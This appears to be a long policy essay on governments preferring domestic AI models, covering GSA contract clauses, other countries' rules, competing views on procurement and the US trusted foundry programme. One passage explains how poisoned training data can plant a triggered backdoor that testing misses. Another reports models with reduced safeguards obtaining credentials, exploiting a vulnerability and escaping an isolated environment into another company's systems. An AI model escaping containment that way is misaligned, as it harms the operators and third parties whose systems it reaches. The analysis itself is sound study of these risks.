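# Buying national AI: how a preference for domestic models affects protection against sabotage and the spread of safety practices

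## What it means for a state to prefer its own AI models

Sovereign AI procurement is government purchasing that favours AI models developed, owned, controlled or run within the buyer's own country or bloc. Most of the models involved are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models, so a government elsewhere that wants one usually has to depend on a foreign supplier. The US and Chinese governments have their own reasons for excluding models from the other country.

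Officials defend the preference on economic, cultural and security grounds. The economic and cultural grounds include jobs and a model that handles the national language well. The security concern is that a foreign supplier, or a government with power over it, might read what officials type into a model, change how the model behaves, or cut off access. Events in 2026 have given officials more reason to worry about losing access. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the US government as curtailing access abroad to the most advanced American models, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that access can be lost in practice.

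The main danger is sabotage, in which someone with access to a system or its supply chain deliberately degrades, alters or disables it. Buying domestic models might reduce this and other dangers, or it might only change who can cause them. If each government buys from its own developer, the precautions that leading developers take against severe risks may also spread less easily between countries.

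### From outright bans to scoring bonuses

A national preference is any purchasing rule that gives weight to a supplier's or a model's nationality. These rules differ in how much they exclude and in how they define nationality.

The strictest form is a domestic-only rule, which bars an agency from buying foreign AI. Its effect depends on what counts as domestic. A model can have an American owner, be trained in Norway on data labelled in Kenya, and include a component that a Chinese laboratory released for free, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide which of those facts matter.

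Under a foreign-control test, the buyer asks whether a foreign government could direct, compel or disable the supplier, regardless of where the product was made. This test and a location test can give opposite results. A model built in Texas by the subsidiary of a foreign state-owned company passes the location test but fails the control test. A model that a domestic company built partly in an overseas office may do the reverse.

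Bans on named suppliers leave the market open to every firm not on a list. They are easy to apply, but a listing reflects a government's decision at a given date, and governments revise these decisions. US defence purchasing rules bar "Chinese military companies", which the Defense Department (DOD) names in a public register called the 1260H list. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, was on the list, but in July 2026 DOD's *Class Deviation* (2026) instructed contracting officers not to treat it as a Chinese military company on that basis. The instruction changed Alibaba's legal position without any change in its products.

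Hosting requirements govern where a model runs and where its data is stored, but they can leave open where the model comes from. A ministry could satisfy a strict hosting rule by running a foreign open-weight model on servers on its own premises. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. The foreign developer could not see the ministry's data or switch the model off, but anything it had hidden in the parameters would still be there.

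The mildest forms of preference are subsidies and scoring advantages. A government pays for a domestic developer's computing power, or gives domestic bids extra points or a notional discount, and foreign suppliers may still compete. They can still be excluded in practice, because a government that has spent heavily on a national supplier (a developer it funds or favours as the domestic source of models) will find it awkward to buy from anyone else.

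### One American clause, rewritten twice

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the standing contracts through which much of the US federal government buys commercial products, so a clause it adds to them reaches many agencies at once. In March 2026 it circulated a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) limited contractors to "American AI Systems", which it defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". The draft also prohibited foreign systems, including any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled.

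This domestic-only rule was unstable. Its definition concerned a place, but its prohibition concerned a company's nationality, so a model trained in California by a foreign firm's laboratory would have met the definition and broken the prohibition. The word "components" caused even more trouble, because commercial models rely on open-source software and published research from all over the world, and probably few could have qualified on a literal reading. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the prohibition covered even foreign-origin open-source parts of a model, and that industry criticized it immediately.

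GSA published a rewrite on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August because, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), it wanted feedback on a complex subject before acting. The rewrite dropped the flat ban. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of LLMs developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated entities that are subject to US law and free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code, published research or globally operated infrastructure, would be acceptable if they introduced no security or foreign-control risk.

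The June draft combined a test for foreign control with a preference for domestic models that was a matter of degree. Its nationality rules were less strict than those in the March draft, but it covered more contracts. The March draft applied only to one family of GSA contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. Pullin and colleagues point out that the June draft covered every GSA-administered contract in which an LLM would process government data, except where the model was embedded in a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase.

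GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign ownership or control where changes to a model could covertly affect the government's data, outputs or decisions "without changing the contracting entity". A country-of-origin label does not protect against this, because someone with leverage over the contractor can alter the model while the contractor remains a properly incorporated American company.

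The comments showed that the firm signing the contract often knows little about the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) stress in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that obligations had to flow down the whole supply chain, to developers and operators who might have no contract with the government. The proposed clause also required contractors to certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with non-US laws or policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, replied in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that commercial model providers typically do not share that information with their customers. Contractors would therefore have to certify facts about foreign control that they often could not get.

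The other main objection concerned open models. BSA (2026), a software industry group, asked GSA to drop the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents federal contractors, welcomed the move towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also unhappy about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wanted the duties to fall on whoever handles government data, regardless of who developed the model.

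At the end of September, GSA issued its final AI contract clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that prime contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose architecture, parameters, code and data are all public, or to other open-source components. This exemption does not cover open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters but not the training code or data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the same definitions and adds that GSA planned to include the clause in its schedule contracts through an update on 6 November. A formal rulemaking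 with public comment is still to come.

The treatment of open models is the most interesting change, because it makes the weight of nationality depend on how much of a model outsiders can inspect. The exception is narrow, since most well-known free models are open-weight only and do not qualify. The prime contractor also remains responsible for the clause as a whole.

A foreign-control test also doesn't address pressure from the buyer's own government, which could fall on a supplier that had passed every test of nationality. The final clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that this wording still leaves a little room for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though he thought the final text much better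 balanced than the drafts.

### Other governments on the same scale

Elsewhere the preference more often takes the form of money or hosting rules than of a ban on foreign models.

France tests for foreign control mainly in cloud services. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants the SecNumCloud label only to providers based in the EU, and caps non-European shareholdings at 24% individually and 39% together. A 2024 law steers the state's most sensitive data towards hosts that can shield it from non-European authorities. In a €180 million cloud tender opened in October 2025, the European Commission required bidders to reach minimum levels of independence from non-EU control and offered points for exceeding them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to developers who sell in Europe wherever they are based.

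South Korea and India rely mainly on subsidies. In August 2025, the South Korean science ministry picked five domestic teams to compete for public support to build a national model. A dispute followed over foreign components in the entries. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), part of which pays for computing power for Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

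The United Arab Emirates funds a domestic family of models, Falcon, through a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, and welcomes OpenAI and other American companies as partners in a very large data centre in the country. Its preference is towards the mild end, with a strong interest in hosting. China is closer to the strict end. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could sway public opinion, which gives the state a say over which models reach users. Since January 2026, Chinese public buyers have also treated domestic goods as 20% cheaper than their real price when comparing bids. Goods count as domestic if they are made in China, whoever owns the factory. The discount is for physical products, so it applies more clearly to AI hardware than to models.

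### Assurance, and two kinds of evidence for it

These rules make a government safer to the extent that they increase assurance, meaning confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it should and nothing harmful besides. Security engineers usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a model that helps a benefits office assess claims, confidentiality fails if an outsider can read the claimants' medical records, integrity fails if someone has altered the model so that it wrongly rejects claims from one district, and availability fails if the supplier turns the model off.

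National preferences protect confidentiality, availability and integrity to different degrees. Domestic hosting helps confidentiality most, and it also helps availability considerably when the government holds its own copy of the model. Excluding suppliers that a foreign state can compel removes one way each of the three can fail. Integrity is harder to protect, because a model with altered behaviour can run on a domestic server under a domestic company's name and work normally nearly all the time.

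A buyer can look for two sorts of evidence that a model has not been tampered with. Evidence about the maker covers ownership, legal jurisdiction, staff vetting and the security of premises. It supports the inference that the maker's staff are unlikely to have tampered with the model and that outsiders would have had trouble doing so. The US trusted foundry programme for military microchips relied largely on this sort of evidence. Evidence about the product comes from testing the model's behaviour, inspecting its parameters or going through its training data. Provenance is the documented origin of a model's data, code, base weights, developers and later changes. It connects the two sorts of evidence because it is a history of the product whose reliability depends on the people who kept it.

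GSA asked for conditions on both the maker and the product. The nationality conditions concern the maker, as does the March draft's requirement that contractors give 30 days' notice before adding a new service provider. For the product, that draft gave the government the right to run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, which the final clause keeps. It also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before it replaced the old one. GSA listed bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as subjects for the tests, along with anything else the government chose, but did not list deliberate tampering. The June draft also let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. The government would therefore have had to do much of its own checking by giving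 the system inputs and examining the outputs.

The limits of outside checking are clearest with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour placed in a system that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Suppose a city uses a model to flag suspicious invoices, and somebody with access to the training material has slipped in a few hundred fake invoices that contain the phrase "with warm seasonal thanks", all marked as sound. The model learns to catch fraud, but it also learns that invoices with this phrase are fine. It does very well when the city tests it on ten thousand old invoices, because none of them contains the phrase. A year later, a supplier adds the phrase to a bill for work that nobody did, and the model does not flag it.

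An auditor reading the software would find no suspicious line of code, because the rule is only a slight pattern across the model's many parameters. The developer's nationality would not show whether someone had tampered with the model either. A foreign intelligence service could have planted the examples, but so could a disgruntled employee at home, or a stranger who posted them on a website from which the developer later collected data.

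### Safety practices and how they spread

Sabotage involves someone tampering with a system, but developers also worry about what a very capable model could do, or help someone do, without any tampering. It could assist in making a biological weapon, break into critical networks, or act against its operators' instructions. Frontier safety practices are the measures leading developers take to address these severe risks. They test models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect model weights from theft, give outside evaluators access, and report incidents. They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set the thresholds for stronger safeguards and state which capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

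Norm diffusion is the process by which a practice adopted by some firms or states becomes expected of others. A law can require the practice, firms can copy it from a respected rival, and employees can take it to new jobs. Evaluators who work with several developers can apply the same standards to each. Procurement can also spread the practice when a large customer requires it in its contracts.

The GSA clause shows how government purchasing can either spread safety practices or weaken them. Contractors must tell the government within seven days of any material change that lowers a model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. This modest duty could become routine across the industry if enough sellers want federal business. But the March draft also barred a system from refusing requests on the basis of its developer's own discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues had flagged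 that provision as a serious problem for products with built-in safety guardrails, and GSA removed it in June. If it had stayed, the US government would have used its purchasing power to weaken a practice that developers had adopted voluntarily.

If a government buys only domestic AI models, foreign developers have no commercial reason to meet its safety conditions, and it has no contractual right to see their test results. The government can ask a great deal of a national supplier that is assured of its business, but it may be reluctant to enforce conditions that would leave the country without a supplier.

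## Four views on buying AI at home

Governments that prefer domestic AI worry about depending on foreigners, but their advisers, suppliers and critics disagree about whether the preference makes anyone safer. They take four main positions. The home-supplier view is that a state is safer buying from companies it can inspect and punish. The testing view is that a model's origin is weak evidence of its safety, so buyers should test whatever they buy. The import view is that national preference divides scarce expertise among weak suppliers, and that most states should import from several sources or pool their efforts with allies. Supporters of the contract view are more hopeful about national buyers, who they think can use their contracts to make safety practices more common.

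These positions overlap. A government could buy its military models at home, test every model it uses and still import most of its AI.

### Suppliers a state can reach

The home-supplier view is that, for sensitive work, a state should buy from suppliers that answer only to its own law. A government can run background checks on the engineers who train a model at a domestic company, send inspectors into the data centre, demand records and prosecute anyone who tampers. It can do almost none of this to a company in Shenzhen, and its reach into an allied country depends on that country's cooperation. A foreign government can also order a developer in its own jurisdiction to hand over data, alter a model or stop serving a customer, and the developer may have no lawful way to refuse.

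Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, holds a version of this view. In July 2026 he wrote to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models, and his office announced the letter in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026). He warned that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors and that auditing them could give only limited assurance. He wants American developers to serve the whole market, from "high-assurance, mission-critical applications" in defence and infrastructure to cheap models for everyday commercial work.

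The home-supplier view can hold even if a domestic company employs a saboteur, because it requires only that tampering be harder to carry out and easier to punish at home. Cotton's doubts about auditing also support this view. If nobody can reliably find a hidden trigger by examining a model, then knowing who built it, and under whose authority, may be the best evidence a buyer can get.

Cotton's case concerns a rival power and applies less well to suppliers in friendly countries. For a ministry in Paris or Seoul, the nearest equivalent concern is that an American developer has to obey the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call access to the most capable models "a privilege granted by the producing state". Their main example is the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The US Commerce Department told the company to obtain licences before providing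 its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. This is better evidence that governments can compel suppliers than anything in Cotton's letter, but it is evidence about availability, not backdoors.

Cotton says the US has the best closed models but concedes that there are "alarming gaps" in the rest of the domestic supply, because Chinese developers have made so much progress. American companies already weigh nationality against price. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models, which cost far less.

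A government's power over a domestic supplier also doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets this as a sign that officials would not leave national-security AI to private companies with their own usage policies. He recommends that governments hold the model weights themselves, since a vendor can't withdraw weights the buyer already has. This works equally well with a foreign model.

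### Testing every model, wherever it comes from

People who hold the testing view point out that a buyer can learn from a model's origin who had the opportunity to tamper with it, but not whether anyone did. A model labelled domestic may also contain foreign components. They conclude that a government should apply the same checks to every model and should not treat the maker's nationality as a reason to trust it. Pentagon officials took this approach to microchips in 2020, under the name "zero trust".

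The best-known recent defence of openness in AI is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, among them Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. The signatories also include Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, their countries' best-known AI developers.

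The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Published weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. The signatories compare this with open-source software, where they say "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Still, outsiders can run far more tests on a model they can download than on one they can only use through its owner's website.

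The statement doesn't mention China or government purchasing, so it supports the testing view only indirectly. Two days earlier, the Little Tech Association, a new group of almost 200 startups and their backers, had addressed Chinese models directly in a letter to President Trump, Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The startups asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", alongside world-leading American ones, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. They also argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading in other markets, as The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese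 open* notes.

The startups were asking about models that they can download and run themselves, which avoids most of the risks of using a service run by a foreign company. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says that with a downloaded model, "your data stays on your infrastructure, under your security controls, subject to your audits". The remaining risk is anything the developer hid in the parameters, which is also the hardest thing to test for.

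A domestic label can offer some reassurance when tests are imperfect, although the usual objection is right that the same tests would miss backdoors in domestic models too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer thinks 2% of foreign models and 0.2% of domestic ones contain a backdoor, and that its tests catch half of all backdoors and never raise a false alarm. Among the models that pass, about 1% of the foreign ones and 0.1% of the domestic ones still have a backdoor. Testing has halved both risks, but a foreign model is still ten times as risky. If the tests caught 99% of backdoors, the remaining risks would be about 0.02% and 0.002%, and few buyers would care about the difference. Origin therefore matters most to buyers whose tests are poor and who have good reason to think one maker is more likely to tamper than another.

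Some opponents of a ban deny that there is much to test for. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the news site Axios that claims of Chinese backdoors were a misconception, as Luke James reported for Tom's Hardware. His claim is much stronger than anything the testing view depends on, and his company sells the chips that run these models.

Buyers can also limit what a model is able to do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in how people deploy and contain models. Any organisation can apply containment measures on its own machines, whichever country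 the model comes from.

The July statement concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't take back weights it has released, and modified versions are hard to trace. A copy that a government gets from a third party may therefore not be the model the developer published.

Anthropic's response combines rules based on a model's origin with one that applies regardless of origin. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. It wants governments to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands and to stop developers from training models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale. It would also require "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Its example is biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus long before anyone could develop a defence. That sort of test measures what a malicious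 user could do with a model. A model could pass it and still contain a backdoor, or fail it even though nobody had tampered with the model.

Testing also can't reveal commercial dependence that develops around a model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's release of free models to Huawei's expansion in telecoms: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." A ministry that downloads a clean model might still end up relying on cloud services and tools from the model's home country to run it.

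### Importing from several sources and pooling with allies

The import view is based on the scarcity of the resources needed to build AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the US and China. It finds that middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources but without the leading developers, lack nearly everything they would need, from skilled people to chips. Woodward and Rogoyski say the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most capable models. Brookings doubts that separate national efforts costing a few billion dollars each would shift the balance of power much. So a state that buys only from a domestic developer will probably get a weaker model.

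Safety specialists may be as scarce as chips. Testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights from theft and investigating incidents all require them, and ten national developers would each need a team. Shared rules could also reach fewer models. A safety law in a large market affects everyone who uses a model sold in many countries, but it may never affect a model sold only to one government. These conclusions go somewhat further than the published arguments, which are mostly about money and capability. They hold only if specialists are that scarce and small developers can't borrow them from larger ones or from public institutes.

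Advocates of importing still want governments to keep some capabilities at home. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. Woodward and Rogoyski propose overlapping protections. Governments would negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic machines, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool capability with their neighbours, and continue to train people and improve basic cyber security.

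The most detailed plan is in *Import Imperatives* by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He argues that middle powers need frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) because their companies, public services and defences will face rivals who have it, but he thinks they are very unlikely to build it themselves. He considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile a basis for a national economy, since young companies keep changing their prices and products. Instead, he proposes that governments sign long-term framework agreements with the major developers, covering both the state's own use and the terms on which private firms buy.

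Leicht sorts the dangers of importing into three levels, each with its own remedy:

- **Worse terms.** The supplier raises prices or stops offering its best model. A buyer can protect itself by building software that lets it swap one supplier's model for another's.
- **Shortage.** The exporter decides that its limited computing power has better uses than serving foreigners. Nobody can stockpile AI the way they stockpile oil, so the buyer should contract with data centres in several countries and keep some capacity at home.
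- **A complete cut-off.** The state should run its national-security applications on secure machines of its own. It could also share a fallback developer, such as Mistral, with close allies.

The third danger is the main objection to importing. Leicht replies that full independence costs too much in normal times, and that a country which pays for it will be "broke by the time wartime comes around". He concedes that no arrangement removes the risk of a cut-off. His plan is also weak here because it keeps the US as the main partner. Contracts with four American developers protect a buyer well against one company's prices, but all four have to obey the US government.

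Importing AI models can spread standards. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that foreign firms wanting restricted American models would have to meet standards, probably set by the US government, for their cyber security, general security and ties to China. A release from Cotton's office also presents American models abroad as a way for the US to shape other countries' standards. But this mainly spreads good security, and a customer could meet all of the requirements Leicht describes without learning how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

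Leicht is most critical of how governments treat national suppliers. He argues that once ministers have put a few hundred million into a developer, they will keep giving it another year to succeed because admitting failure is embarrassing. They may also protect it by burdening foreign competitors with regulation or by directing public purchasing towards it. He would give such companies limited help that doesn't come at the expense of imports, and says they can "only ever be a small part" of a national strategy. It is still possible to favour imports and regret the loss of domestic companies. Chatham House now counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for the UK.

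### Safety terms in national contracts

On the contract view, national preference is a given, and governments could get other benefits from it. A state that funds a developer or guarantees it business can require frontier safety practices in the contract, such as dangerous-capability tests before each release. Officials who work closely with a developer learn how to evaluate models still in training, which foreign customers seldom see. A country with its own developer and experienced evaluators might also have more influence in negotiations over international rules.

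This view has no manifesto comparable to the July statement, and its strongest parts come from people who doubt the view as a whole. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht rejects the idea that middle powers can constrain American and Chinese developers through their own laws. He notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and that developers who find a rule too annoying can turn to the US administration for help. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a very effective tool, but doubts that anyone will enforce it once it becomes a real burden.

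Yet Leicht writes that middle powers might influence AI development again if they reach "a position of strength" by pursuing their national interests. For him, that strength includes factories, chip-making equipment and other things the AI industry needs, so it doesn't depend on owning a model. A supporter of the contract view would say that a good national developer adds to that strength.

One objection is that each new developer adds to the competition, which tempts everyone to skip precautions. Leicht reports that AI safety advocates have been reluctant to support European model development for this reason, though he doesn't find it persuasive. A defender can reply that much larger companies are already racing, and that a supplier with a guaranteed customer has less reason to rush. This reply works better for a modest national supplier than for one trying to catch up with the leaders.

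Importers can also put safety terms in their contracts, and Leicht's framework agreements would be a natural place for them. National preference changes how much the supplier needs the buyer. A mid-sized government might provide most of its national supplier's income but a tiny fraction of OpenAI's, so it can demand a lot from the national supplier and very little from OpenAI. But OpenAI's practices matter far more to the rest of the world. The contract view therefore needs some way for good practices to spread from small national developers to large ones, for instance through staff who change jobs or joint purchasing by several governments.

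### How the June 2026 shutdown moved one analyst

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht treated a complete cut-off as a distant possibility. He called it "a nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business. The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its leading model, Fable 5. In *The Moonshot*, written just afterwards, Leicht (2026) judged that the administration had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had barely considered its allies, which meant that a country could now lose access as a side effect of another country's domestic politics.

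This changed his estimate of how far anyone could rely on the US, and he worked out what would follow if things continued this way. If the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can depend on access to American AI, then a country that wants real sovereignty needs its own frontier model, whatever the cost. He had always accepted that logic but disputed the premises, and he now thought the evidence for them was growing.

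He estimated the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, far more than any single middle power could afford. More than half would go on computing power, including about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. Around $65 billion would pay for staff, many of them hired from American developers, and another $80 billion would buy political support through measures such as energy subsidies. The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. If the US government blocked chip sales, the members would threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. With luck, the project might have a frontier model about two years after it started.

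The plan reverses Leicht's advice on public purchasing. Member governments would buy mainly from the project and might have to push their private sectors to do the same. Leicht had attacked this sort of protection when the favoured company was second-rate, and he still calls it "a recipe for disaster" in that case. His objection was always to making people use inferior AI, so it does not apply if the domestic model is as good as any other.

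The plan also includes something close to the contract view. Each country would appoint a senior "project czar" with a team of specialists, modelled on the British taskforce that became the first government AI safety institute. The czars and their teams would keep the developer responsive to governments on safety and national security. But Leicht would keep them entirely separate from the technical work to protect it from bureaucracy, and this separation would limit how much they could learn about evaluating models.

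Leicht did not recommend the project. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he wrote, and he went back to access deals as the best realistic choice. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, given while Fable was still unavailable, he proposed that middle powers build data centres for American developers in return for the same access that the US market gets. The developers would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington on their hosts' behalf. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that the developers would be powerless if the government decided to cut access. Leicht called the Fable case "a red herring", since Americans had lost the model too and nobody had been treated worse than anyone else. He is right that equal access protects a buyer from discrimination, but it does not protect against a general withdrawal, and a hospital or ministry that had built its work around Fable would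 still have lost it.

He also kept his low opinion of fast followers, developers that stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that a country does better to import the best models if access to them remains open, and that a slightly older model won't help if access closes. This leaves out much ordinary government work, which a slightly older model can do well. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls *The Moonshot* the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing, since it dismisses everything short of a project its author doesn't expect to happen.

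Others drew different conclusions from the same shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski recommended several partial protections, including open-weight models, which they consider both more capable and more exposed to political risk than most people assume. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, also warned that customers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty", according to Fortune. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* faults Europe for moving too slowly both on building its own AI and on securing access to American models. All of them now took the risk of a cut-off seriously, but they differed on what a country had the means to do about it and on how much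 worse the alternatives were.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about sabotage depends on whether buyers can find a backdoor by testing or inspecting a model. If they can, the model's nationality adds little and the testing view is mostly right. If they can't, evidence about the maker becomes more valuable, but only if background checks and inspections catch or deter people who tamper, and only if the parts of the model where someone could hide something are domestic. A national developer that adapts a foreign base model, one that has already been trained, may pass on anything hidden in it.

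The home-supplier and import views also make different assumptions about who can change a government's model or switch it off, and how often they will. Foreign governments have this power over suppliers in their jurisdiction, and the buyer's own government has it over domestic suppliers. The harm a foreign cut-off would do depends on whether the buyer holds a copy of the model and how good its fallback is.

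On safety practices, supporters of the import and contract views disagree about how far national suppliers lag behind the leading companies, and whether those suppliers have fewer people working on safety as a result. They also disagree about how good safety practices spread. If developers adopt them mostly because of laws in large markets, or because they copy the leading companies, a small government's contract will change little outside its own supplier. Supporters of the contract view need evidence that purchasing conditions have changed what other developers do.

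## What the US trusted foundry programme achieved and why it changed

The home-supplier view depends on whether vetting a supplier gives a government good reason to trust its products. For most of two decades, DOD acted on the idea that it does, buying custom microchips for its most sensitive systems from American plants whose staff and premises it had checked. This arrangement became known as the trusted foundry programme. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The programme gave DOD a secure source of advanced chips for about ten years, but DOD then lost access to the most advanced ones. A panel of experts later concluded that the programme mainly protected secrets and relied on an unchecked assumption that nobody had tampered with the chips.

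### Ten years with IBM, one year at a time

In the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, met much of the need for secure chips through its own laboratory. By the early 2000s many American chip companies no longer had factories, and most manufacturing was in Asia. In October 2003, according to Defense Industry Daily, deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure the chips in weapons, intelligence and communications systems. The following year the Department of Defense (DOD) and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program, with IBM as the only provider of secure foundry services (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

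The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) shows that the NSA had negotiated an IBM contract with ten one-year options, running through fiscal year 2013. The deal could last ten years, but the government chose each year whether to continue. Blessing therefore fairly describes it as a ten-year contract, and *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) fairly calls it an annual one. The latter is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The contract was also "take or pay", which means that the buyer owes an agreed amount even if it orders less than it planned.

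The programme cost about $41 million in fiscal year 2007. About $24 million went on chips, $10 million on software and licensed designs, and just under $6 million on security upgrades. Certifying other suppliers cost about $1.3 million, or 3% of the total. In 2006 the programme supplied more than 150 different chips and over 10,000 production wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.

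The budget document gives the purpose as avoiding "counterfeit, tampered, sabotaged or suborned parts". Its commitment on quality is that parts will meet IBM's standard commercial requirements and that IBM will replace damaged ones free of charge, but a chip with a hidden extra function could meet those requirements.

DOD had reason to focus on who made its chips because the chips themselves were hard to check. In *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers judged that modern programmable chips were too complex for anyone to feasibly evaluate their trustworthiness. That complexity also made it hard to confirm that a design worked when nobody had tampered with it. The task force wanted DOD to fund research into chips that would be easier to check, much as engineers had already learned to design chips that were easier to test for faults.

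### How a plant becomes trusted

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a DOD agency, vets the suppliers. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, DMEA works with a prospective supplier under a cooperative research agreement, on a two-year cycle. The company needs security clearances for its site and its staff. DMEA assesses the integrity of the staff and of the processes they use to design, make or distribute chips. If satisfied, it accredits the company for that work and reviews the accreditation every year.

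Accreditation can cover one of a company's manufacturing processes and not another. For classified chips, cleared staff oversee the handling of the silicon wafers and the masks used to print circuit patterns onto them. By 2007 the programme also covered firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. Unlike IBM, these firms got no guaranteed business, though they could use their status to bid for government contracts. Participants at a National Academies meeting heard three reasons why a supplier might not want accreditation: it was expensive, the defence market was small, and some companies were afraid of failing.

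A buyer with a chip from an accredited plant knows that the government has vetted the people who handled it, and that outsiders would have had trouble seeing the design or reaching the production line. Accreditation doesn't establish that the chip does only what it should. Someone at a design firm could add a small circuit that disables a radio when it receives a certain signal. If nobody notices the change before the design reaches the foundry, the foundry will manufacture the altered chip, even though its building is secure and its staff are cleared.

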